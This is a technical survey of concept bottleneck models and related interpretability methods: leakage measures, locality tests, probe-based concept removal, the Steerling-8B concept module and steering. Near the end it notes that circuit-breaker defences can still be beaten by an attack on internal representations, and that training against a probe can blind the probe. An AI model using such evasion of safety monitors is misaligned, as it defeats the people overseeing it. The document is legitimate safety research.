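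According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) attribute leakage to this kind of gap. If the image contains information about the label that the concepts don't, training encourages the concept units to carry it. The odd-and-even test shows that the units can also carry useful information when training doesn't encourage it.

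### Scoring the leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures leakage as excess mutual information. In the example with c and z, the true concept contains no information about the label and the unit's output contains one bit, so the whole bit is leakage. The same comparison for pairs of concepts shows whether the unit for "black wings" contains more information about "black tail" than the true "black wings" concept does. Birds with black wings often do have black tails, so a score that ignored this correlation would wrongly count it as leakage.

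The oracle impurity score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to AUCs. Let P be a table of how well each of k units predicts each concept, and let T be the same table for the true concepts. Then

score = 2‖P − T‖ / k

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose there are two independent concepts. Each unit predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.65 instead of 0.5. The two excesses of 0.15 give a score of 0.21, while a pure model would score 0. A companion, the niche impurity score, measures how well the other units predict a concept together. It can detect information that is spread too thinly to show up in any single unit.

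These scores require true concept labels, and they can detect leakage between two concepts only if both are in the set. If z is an unlabeled property, neither impurity score will detect it, but the excess information about the label would still reveal it.

### Hard concepts, side channels and separate stages

One remedy for this leak is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the classifier uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Accuracy was high when the classifier used probabilities and fell to about 50%, as it should, when it used rounded values. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, so the paper runs the concept network repeatedly with random units switched off, rounds each prediction and averages the results. This restored some accuracy where uncertainty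 mattered, without reintroducing the leak.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues that hard models by definition cannot leak if their concept detectors never train on the task. This seems too strong, because a detector's mistakes can depend on the label. Suppose half of all crows and half of all gulls have their beaks open. A detector that outputs "open" for 70% of the crows and 30% of the gulls can be right on 80% of the images. Its rounded outputs would then identify the bird 70% of the time, although the true concept allows only 50%. Hard concepts can also carry a surprising amount of information when there are many of them. With 100 random planes, the rounded values were still enough to distinguish odd digits from even ones 78.3% of the time.

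A side channel carries the missing information separately, in the hope that the concept units will then encode only their own concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their model with two of the three concepts. The new unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, which could still be predicted from the labelled units with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with about 0.75 without the extra unit. Even when a side channel works, correcting a concept has less effect on the model's answer because the answer also depends on the side channel.

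Joint training gives concept detectors an incentive to leak. Training them before the task removes that incentive, but the detectors in the odd-and-even experiment were trained this way and still leaked. In LCRReg's tests of shortcut removal, training in stages also did worse than training on everything together.

Almudévar and colleagues think the fault lies in the concept loss itself. It requires each unit to contain its concept but never requires the unit to contain nothing else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy it. They add a penalty that, for a yes-or-no concept, amounts to

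(a − t)²

where a is the unit's activation and t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example, the outputs 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to logits of 0.41 and 2.20. The penalty pulls both toward 3, and the difference that encoded z shrinks.

A tiny difference in activations could still reveal z, so they also add random noise with a standard deviation of one. If z changes an activation by only 0.1, the best guess of z from the noisy value is right 52% of the time. Interventions also become simpler, since "present" now has a definite value. But a unit with the same target for every striped image can't indicate how striped an image is. Accuracy also has to fall if the concepts leave out something the task needs. In the example with c and z, a model without leakage can only guess.

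### The information-bottleneck penalty

Galliamov and colleagues penalise everything the concepts reveal about the image. If X is the image, H the features from which the network computes its concepts, C the predicted concepts and Y the label, they maximise

I(H; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C)

In the version that estimates the last term directly, training minimises

task loss + concept loss + β × I(X; C)

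apart from a constant. To estimate I(X; C), the network outputs an average and a spread for each concept and draws a random value from that range. The estimate compares how likely this value is for the image in question with how likely it is across other images.

This objective still allows leakage that helps the task. In the example with c and z, encoding z reduces the task loss by 0.69 and adds 0.69β to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss for any β below 1. Galliamov and colleagues used 0.5. When β is above 1, representing c adds more to the penalty than it removes from the concept loss, so no value of β would remove z and keep c. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it applies only to information beyond the concept, so a developer can increase its weight without penalizing the concept itself.

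Galliamov and colleagues tested their penalty on three datasets and on what they count as six families of bottleneck model. The table gives class accuracy in percent, first without the penalty and then with the version above. The last column gives the oracle impurity score on the bird photographs, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (aPY) | Impurity, birds |
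|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.5 | 85.3 → 85.6 | not given | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | not given | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 79.7 → 86.0 | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 → 64.6 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.8 | not given |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 4.30 → 2.57 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.6 | 86.9 → 87.7 | 8.74 → 6.07 |
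| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 | 3.90 → 2.72 |

Accuracy rose for every model on birds and objects, so less leakage did not come with lower accuracy. On animals the changes were tiny, with some increases and some decreases. IntCEM, which represents each concept with vectors, had the most leakage before and after.

Correcting concepts also worked better with the penalty. As Galliamov and colleagues replaced increasingly many of the soft joint model's bird concepts with the true values, accuracy averaged 64.6% with the penalty and 54.4% without. Accuracy rose steadily with the penalty but dipped partway through without it. Such a dip would be expected if some of the units carried information beyond their concepts.

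These are good results, but it's less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason. In the soft joint model, the concepts carried more information about the image with the penalty than without it, although the penalty is supposed to reduce that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the original model had discarded useful features along with the noise. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 also made almost no difference to accuracy on birds, which stayed between 72.4% and 72.9%. Adding the penalty to the soft joint model also means drawing its concept values at random, which the original doesn't do, and this noise could account for some of the benefit. Training the same noisy model with β = 0 would show whether it does.

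The choice of concepts affected impurity more than the penalty did. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts most informative about the species, the soft joint model's impurity rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty lowered it only to 13.23. The scores for the other datasets are less trustworthy. On the animal dataset, the scores reported for ProbCBM and AR-CBM without the penalty match the bird scores to the last digit, including the uncertainties, which suggests a copying error.

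### The right concept from the wrong evidence

A concept score can be free of leakage and still depend on the wrong part of the image. If 95% of black-bodied birds have black tails and 95% of other birds don't, a detector that looks only at the body will get the tail right 95% of the time. The same kind of correlation produced the entangled directions for "red" and "triangle" in Nicolson and colleagues' work.

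Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested for this by changing parts of an image that should be irrelevant to a concept. They began with artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently. The shape on the right therefore revealed nothing about the shape on the left. For each concept j, they searched for the change outside its own region that moved its predicted probability gⱼ the most, and averaged

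max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

over the concepts, where x′ is the altered image. If changes on the right can move the probability of "square on the left" from 0.9 to 0.2, that concept scores 0.7.

The networks had perfect concept and task accuracy, yet every one scored at least 0.4, and those with seven layers scored over 0.9. Deeper networks scored worse even with the same number of parameters. Early stopping, penalties on large weights and training on altered images couldn't bring the score low without reducing accuracy. However, the search could set the irrelevant pixels to any value, so these results concern unrealistic images.

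A milder test blacks out one region of the image. Covering the tail should change the prediction for tail colour, but covering the beak shouldn't. The table gives the average change in a concept's probability after covering its own region and after covering another concept's region.

| Model | Artificial shapes | Birds (CUB) | Everyday photographs (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
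| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour with the whole tail hidden. The majority-vote labels encourage this, since a network that recognises the species from the head will match the tail label.

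On the artificial shapes, the ordinary bottleneck responded mainly to the correct region in the covering test, but it had the worst possible score, 1.000, in the search for harmful changes. A developer who ran only the covering test would have missed this weakness. Raman and colleagues see some promise in the newer models, which scored 0.724 and 0.635 in the search for harmful changes. But covering an object in an everyday photograph changed these models' score for that object by only 0.024, so the score seems to depend very little on whether the object is visible.

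Heatmaps give similar evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the heatmap for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird and the one for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, with both independent and joint training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and found that the maps for several unrelated concepts often highlighted the bird's eye. Someone who saw only the map for an eye concept would have thought the model was using the right part of the image. This evidence is weaker than the covering test because, as Margeloiu and colleagues note, heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

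Raman and colleagues compared the predictions for images with the same true value of a concept but different values for the others, and recorded the largest disagreement. Training on more of the combinations of concept values in the data reduced this disagreement. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on pictures with eight shapes and 0.14 on both sets of photographs. Adding photographs of black-bodied birds with white tails can help the network learn to predict tail color from the tail itself rather than the body. This only works if such birds exist and the labels describe each photograph rather than the species.

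### Removing a concept with a probe

Dreyer and colleagues' gradient penalties can reduce a network's reliance on a known artefact, but they need a direction that represents only the artefact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe usually can't find such a direction. They found that the probe gave some weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the concept's own features.

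An example with two units shows how this can happen. The first unit represents only the concept, and the second represents only a feature the task needs. The probe trains on four images.

| Concept | Activations | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Present | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Absent | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

These conditions are nearly ideal because the first unit separates the groups by itself and the task feature is positive equally often in both groups. But a widest-margin classifier only maximizes its distance from the nearest examples. That distance is 1 if it uses the first unit alone, and 1.41 for all four images if it uses the direction (0.71, 0.71), so the classifier gives the two units equal weight.

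Subtracting each activation's component along this direction produces the last column. Two of the images now have the same activation, although they differ in both the concept and the task feature. Both can still be read perfectly from the other two activations. If the label is the sign of the task feature, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75% for both the label and the concept, so the removal damages the task feature as much as the concept. A second probe would find the direction (0.71, −0.71), and removing that as well would reduce every activation to zero.

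A penalty on sensitivity to the probe's direction also fails, because it would move a correct network toward using the concept. The penalty is 0.5 for the output a2, which ignores the concept, and zero for a2 − a1, which depends on it.

The example assumes that the concept and the task have separate features, that a straight boundary can separate the concept, and that the task feature is correlated with the concept in the images nearest that boundary. The last condition can hold without an overall correlation, so balancing the concept set doesn't fix the problem here. A pattern-CAV would give the correct direction, but only because the concept set is balanced.

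Removing a concept is also an unreliable way to detect whether a network uses it. Some methods delete the concept from the activations and measure whether task accuracy falls. In the example, accuracy would fall by 25 points even for the output a2, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the network relied on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues allow that removal can work when someone can change the concept in the input itself, as with a timestamp.

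### Networks without a bottleneck

Nearly all the experiments on leakage used bottleneck models, where extra information has to pass through the concept units. A network with a concept loss but no bottleneck can keep z in another unit. Its classifier would then get c and z separately, so mixing them would help less. The concept loss still doesn't prevent mixing, so weaker leakage is only a reasonable guess.

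The only direct test outside bottleneck models used concept whitening. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on the digits 1 to 6 to recognise those below 4, and reserved one axis for "is a 1" and another for "is a 2". Both axes passed the usual purity test with AUCs above 0.9. But a second network could still predict from any single axis whether the digit was a 1, whether it was a 2, and whether it was a 3, each with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would give about 83%. In the final layer, the axis for "1" had a weight of 0.874 and the axis for "2" had a weight of 0.056, although both digits count equally toward the answer.

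The purity test missed this because it reduces each axis to one number per image, while the later layers receive a whole map of activations. Whitening also removes only correlation, so the axes can still depend on each other. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, a and a² are uncorrelated, yet a determines a² completely. The result comes from one small network, which Mahinpei and colleagues picked because both of its axes had aligned, whereas only one axis aligned in most of their runs.

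A loss like LCRReg may be more prone to leakage than whitening, because it pushes whole activation vectors into the space of the concepts and so leaves less room outside that space for other information. Corbetta and colleagues did not test for this. A developer could test for it by training a classifier to predict the label from the concept directions alone and comparing its accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the true concepts.

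The argument about probes applies to any layer, with or without a bottleneck, because the arithmetic is the same. It is harder to establish whether it explains the damage in a particular network. An EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on clean skin photographs after fine-tuning with RR-ClArC. This may be because the artefact's direction included useful features, or just because of the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning the same network with a random direction instead would help to distinguish between these explanations.

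## Does concept training work in large language models?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so about a hundred concepts may cover most of the information required. A language model has to predict the next word of almost any text. When the text is "The capital of Mongolia is", the concept "Asian geography" makes city names more likely but doesn't single out Ulaanbaatar. A strict bottleneck would need a concept for nearly every fact, so a concept method for language models has to let the model also use information outside the named concepts.

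Text concepts are also more abstract than image concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) points out that concept models for text mix topics, such as "personal threats", with styles, such as "irony or sarcasm", and have no common format for them. A microaneurysm appears at a specific location in a retinal photograph, but irony may depend on a whole paragraph, so it isn't clear which words should activate the concept.

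The number of labels is also a problem for large language models. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, needs 1.3 million concept labels. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, was trained on 11 billion passages and 33,732 concepts, or about 370 trillion possible labels if every passage is labeled for every concept. Only another model can supply that many, and its mistakes become part of the training target.

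### Concept bottlenecks for text

Text Bottleneck Models, an early design for classifying text, use GPT-4 to propose concepts and to label every text. Sun and colleagues object in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) that this takes several queries per text, which restricted the method to samples of 250 texts. Their models, CB-LLMs, handle datasets of over 500,000 texts and can also generate text. ChatGPT still proposes the concepts, but a smaller network turns texts and concepts into vectors, and the similarity between a text's vector and a concept's vector can replace a label. This takes little computation but is imprecise. For example, the vector for an article about a football club's debts may be close to the vectors for both "sport" and "business", whichever the article is mainly about.

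*Concept Layers* (2025) adds that CB-LLMs remain specific to one task and have concepts only in the last layer. For one set of news articles, the concepts include world, sport, business and technology news, which are also the classes to predict. When the concepts and classes are nearly the same, predicting the classes through the concepts should reduce accuracy only slightly, and steering the model amounts to choosing a topic. Success on such a task is weak evidence that a bottleneck would work for general text.

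### Labelling a trillion tokens

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with concepts from the start. The team wanted concept labels throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. They found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so they built one.

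They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tag each passage with attributes such as its topic and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident". They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a small classifier on 2.3 million of the passages and used it to label the whole training corpus, including 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining data.

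Nearly all the concepts describe what a text is about, and 38% belong to science. Madsen and colleagues class only eight labels as relevant to alignment. The list can therefore describe a text's subject in far more detail than behaviour that might worry an overseer.

The labels are also rough. The same Mistral model rated how well they fitted their passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The classifier's labels, which Steerling-8B trained on, averaged 2.94, just under "moderately present", compared with 3.62 for the original tags and 3.50 for the concepts derived from them. People who rated a sample of 50 passages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model's, so the labels may be somewhat better than these averages indicate.

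A study with people tested whether the concept names made sense. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = (frequency of the word in passages with the concept) / (frequency of the word in all passages)

If "ballot" makes up 1% of the words in passages about elections and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these lists alone. They found the concept recognisable in 55% of cases and borderline in 27%, and the list incoherent in 17%.

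Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. The ratings are good evidence that the names describe real patterns in the text, but they don't show whether anything inside Steerling-8B corresponds to them.

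### Splitting an output score among concepts

A language model ends with an activation vector h, and it computes the logit of each possible next token y as h · W_y, where W_y is a vector for that token. Guide Labs inserted a concept module just before this step. The module writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, adds up the vectors of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The unknown part, u, does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model forms during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The logit then splits in the same way:

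logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

For example, let h = (3, 2) and W_y = (2, 1), so the logit is 8. If "elections" is the only active named concept, with activation 0.5 and vector (4, 0), then k = (2, 0) and the concept contributes 4. If u = (0, 1), the unknown part contributes 1. The residual is (1, 1) and contributes the remaining 3.

The split is exact for any choice of concept vectors, because the residual contains whatever k leaves out. If the vector for "elections" were (0, 4), k would be (0, 2) and contribute 2, the residual would be (3, −1) and contribute 5, and the total would still be 8. An exact split is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest, or that they matter much.

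For the same reason, this module isn't a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense. When the model is in use, the three parts add up to the original h, so all the information in h still reaches the output. Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on the residual by randomly dropping parts of it during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later.

They also removed the residual altogether from a model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the loss on new text was clearly higher throughout. Image models also lose accuracy when everything is forced through concepts, but this test is stricter than most of the image-model tests because the model still had its unnamed concepts.

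The split also covers only the final step. A complicated network computes h and determines which concepts are active, and the module doesn't make that computation easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every part of the model. But since most of the concepts are topics, the explanation for a sentence about elections may often be little more than "elections". Readers can already see the topic from the sentence, and they still don't learn why the model generates one claim rather than another.

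### The four losses

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text, whereas most language models learn only to predict the next token. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a hidden token represents missing information in a form the model has processed constantly in training. An analyst can therefore measure how much an input word matters by comparing it with a hidden token.

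The total loss is

L = L_text + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

with all four terms weighted equally. L_text is the ordinary penalty for filling in the wrong tokens.

L_concept is harder to define, because a label applies to a whole passage and doesn't mark which tokens express the concept. Madsen and colleagues combine the concept's activations at the hidden tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

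p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the passage has the label, the loss is −log 0.64, or 0.45, and a single token with a high activation is enough to make it small. If the passage doesn't have the label, the loss pushes all three activations down, even though a missing label may only mean that the classifier failed to detect the concept.

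L_rec is the squared distance between u and the part of h that the labelled concepts don't account for. If h = (3, 2) and the labelled concepts add up to (2, 0), then u should be (1, 2), and u = (0, 1) has a loss of 2. L_indep penalises correlations between k and u, so that the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones. As with concept whitening, k and u can still depend on each other in other ways when they are uncorrelated. Both losses update only the part of the module that computes u, so neither directly reorganises the rest of the network.

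Training also has to limit leakage into the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and half the time by the middle of pretraining. When they reduced the share replaced to zero in a smaller model, its benchmark scores didn't change, but the words that each concept's vector promotes matched the concept's name less well, with a language model rating the match at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. This suggests that learning to predict text moves the concept vectors away from the meanings of their names unless training constrains them.

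### What the module costs

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without the module. At each of four computing budgets they trained several sizes of model, estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve, and fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = a × (compute)^b

The budgets include the module's own computation, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The last two columns come from a separate fit that estimates the loss a model would approach with unlimited size and data.

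| Type of model | b without module | b with module | Loss floor without | Loss floor with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 0.85 for models with the module (b = −0.070) and by 0.87 for models without it (b = −0.060). Models with the module therefore improve slightly faster as they grow, so the module does not impose a penalty that worsens with scale.

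Madsen and colleagues give a sensible reason not to read the faster improvement as a benefit of the module. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This severely handicaps the smallest models, and part of the faster improvement comes from the handicap shrinking as models grow. The loss floors are even less reliable because their uncertainty ranges with and without the module overlap, though taken literally they imply that the module would make very large models much better at predicting text.

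The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list differ by a factor of 17 for models without the module and 31 for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these. The curve for models with the module predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with the measured 2.72. But measuring the module's effect on loss at that scale would require a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the module.

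Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, first for the base models and then for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
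| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers' average, though the exact gap is 11%, or 6 points. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people would use, is 26% below. Most of these peers date from 2023 and 2024, so matching them is now a modest target.

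However, the whole gap can't be attributed to the concept module. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute than its peers, and its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. Late in pretraining, its training schedule also hid so many of the tokens that its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training, a second phase of 150 billion tokens, recovered much of the loss, but MMLU still ended at 46.4%, compared with 64 to 66% for the four strongest peers. Most of the peers' scores come from their own developers' reports, and differences in how each developer ran the tests could change the averages by several points.

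### How much of the output goes through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 87.6% after mid-training. To calculate it, they add up the absolute sizes of the logit's parts and find the share that doesn't come from the residual. In the elections example, this share is (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 3), or 62.5%.

The 87.6% figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it is only an upper limit on the share that passes through named concepts. The true share could be much lower, and in the example it would be 50%. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and L_rec trains the unnamed ones to capture what the named ones miss.

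Absolute values can also make the concepts look more important than they are. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 3, the concept contribution is 19/22, or 86%. But the two concept parts nearly cancel, so the residual accounts for 3 of the 4 points in the final logit.

The next table shows all four interpretability measures. Alignment is the 1-to-5 rating of how well the words a concept promotes match its name. The predictions come from the trend in smaller models as compute increases.

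| Measure | Predicted | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that a model predicts concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. If a typical passage had ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same average probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0027.

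In the smaller models, all four measures improved with compute, with or without diffusion. Madsen and colleagues conclude that models trained this way become easier to understand as they grow. The trend seems real, but it is less surprising than they suggest. Two of the measures are training losses, which usually fall as models get larger and train on more data. Training also directly encourages concept contribution by dropping parts of the residual. Alignment is the most independent measure because pretraining never optimises it.

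On independence, Steerling-8B did better than one forecast and worse than another. The mid-trained model scored 1.55, where lower is better, and the forecast in the table was 2.16. A second forecast, which accounted for model size and data separately and fitted the smaller models better, was 0.62. None of the four measures tests whether the activation of "elections" leaks information about something else.

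Guide Labs produced all of these figures itself, often with a language model as the judge. It has released the model, so other researchers can test the concepts and the steering. Replicating the comparison of costs would be harder because it requires training many models from scratch.

### Steering with a concept's own vector

Each named concept has a vector, so a user can try to make the model write about a concept by adding its vector to the activations. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each generated text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

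| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse. After pretraining, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the steering vector was added. The model had not been trained with these vectors added, so it had not learned to respond to them.

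Madsen and colleagues therefore included short phases in mid-training in which they added a concept's vector and applied two new losses. One rewarded the model for activating the concept, and the other for giving a high probability to the words with the highest lift. In a shorter run that tested these phases separately, the combined score was 1.09 without them and 1.19 with them. This shows that a model can learn to respond to its own concept vectors with little change in its benchmark scores. But even after the full mid-training, steering only matched what a simple prompt had achieved before mid-training.

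These scores are for adding a concept. Removing one is harder, because a concept's vector raises the logits of some words and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the ones it had lowered. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for academic publishing, the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "breakpoints". They now subtract only where the concept raises a word's logit. If a concept adds 2 to one logit and −1 to another, removing it at three times its strength lowers the first by 6 and leaves the second unchanged. Plain subtraction would have raised the second by 3.

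### Fine-tuning along a direction

Few developers will pretrain a model around a list of concepts, because changing how an already trained model uses one kind of representation is much cheaper.

Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), uses a loss to move a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. The loss penalises a positive cosine between the activations before and after fine-tuning. If the original activation was (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with it and a high penalty, while (−4, 3) has a cosine of 0 and no penalty. A second loss keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. The method needs examples of harmful text, but no direction specified in advance. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the activations, and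 Zou and colleagues found that they often became much longer.

The second loss protects the model's general ability. When Zou and colleagues left examples of refusals out of the text used for this loss, the model resisted attacks better but became less capable. The model may also be less robust than it first seemed. Schwinn (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified attack on the model's internal representation of its input could still succeed.

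Zou and colleagues also considered leaving the model unchanged and using a probe to stop it when harmful activations appear. Fine-tuning a model until the probe no longer responds is risky, because training against a probe can make the probe less informative.

Two methods from 2025 edit the activations during fine-tuning instead of adding a loss. Like P-ClArC in image classifiers, concept ablation fine-tuning removes the activations' component along an unwanted direction, so later layers can't learn to use it.

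Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. It uses persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can extract these vectors automatically from a description of the trait. If the fine-tuning data contain a lot of flattery, adding the flattery vector means the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

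A small calculation shows why this can work. Let a be the model's own activation along the flattery direction, s the amount that the developer adds, and 3 the value that fits the data best. With a squared loss,

loss = (a + s − 3)²

If the developer adds none of the vector (s = 0), training raises the activation a from 0 to 3, and the model learns to flatter. If s = 3, the loss is already zero at a = 0, so training doesn't change a, and the model behaves as it did before once the developer stops adding the vector. But if s = 2, training still raises a to 1, and if s = 4, it lowers a to −1, which could make the model needlessly harsh.

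Both methods change a single direction, so they should do less damage than retraining the whole latent space. But the direction may represent more than the trait, as with artefacts in image classifiers. If the vector for flattery also represents ordinary politeness, preventative steering would keep the model from learning politeness from the same data, and ablation would keep fine-tuning from using that vector at all.
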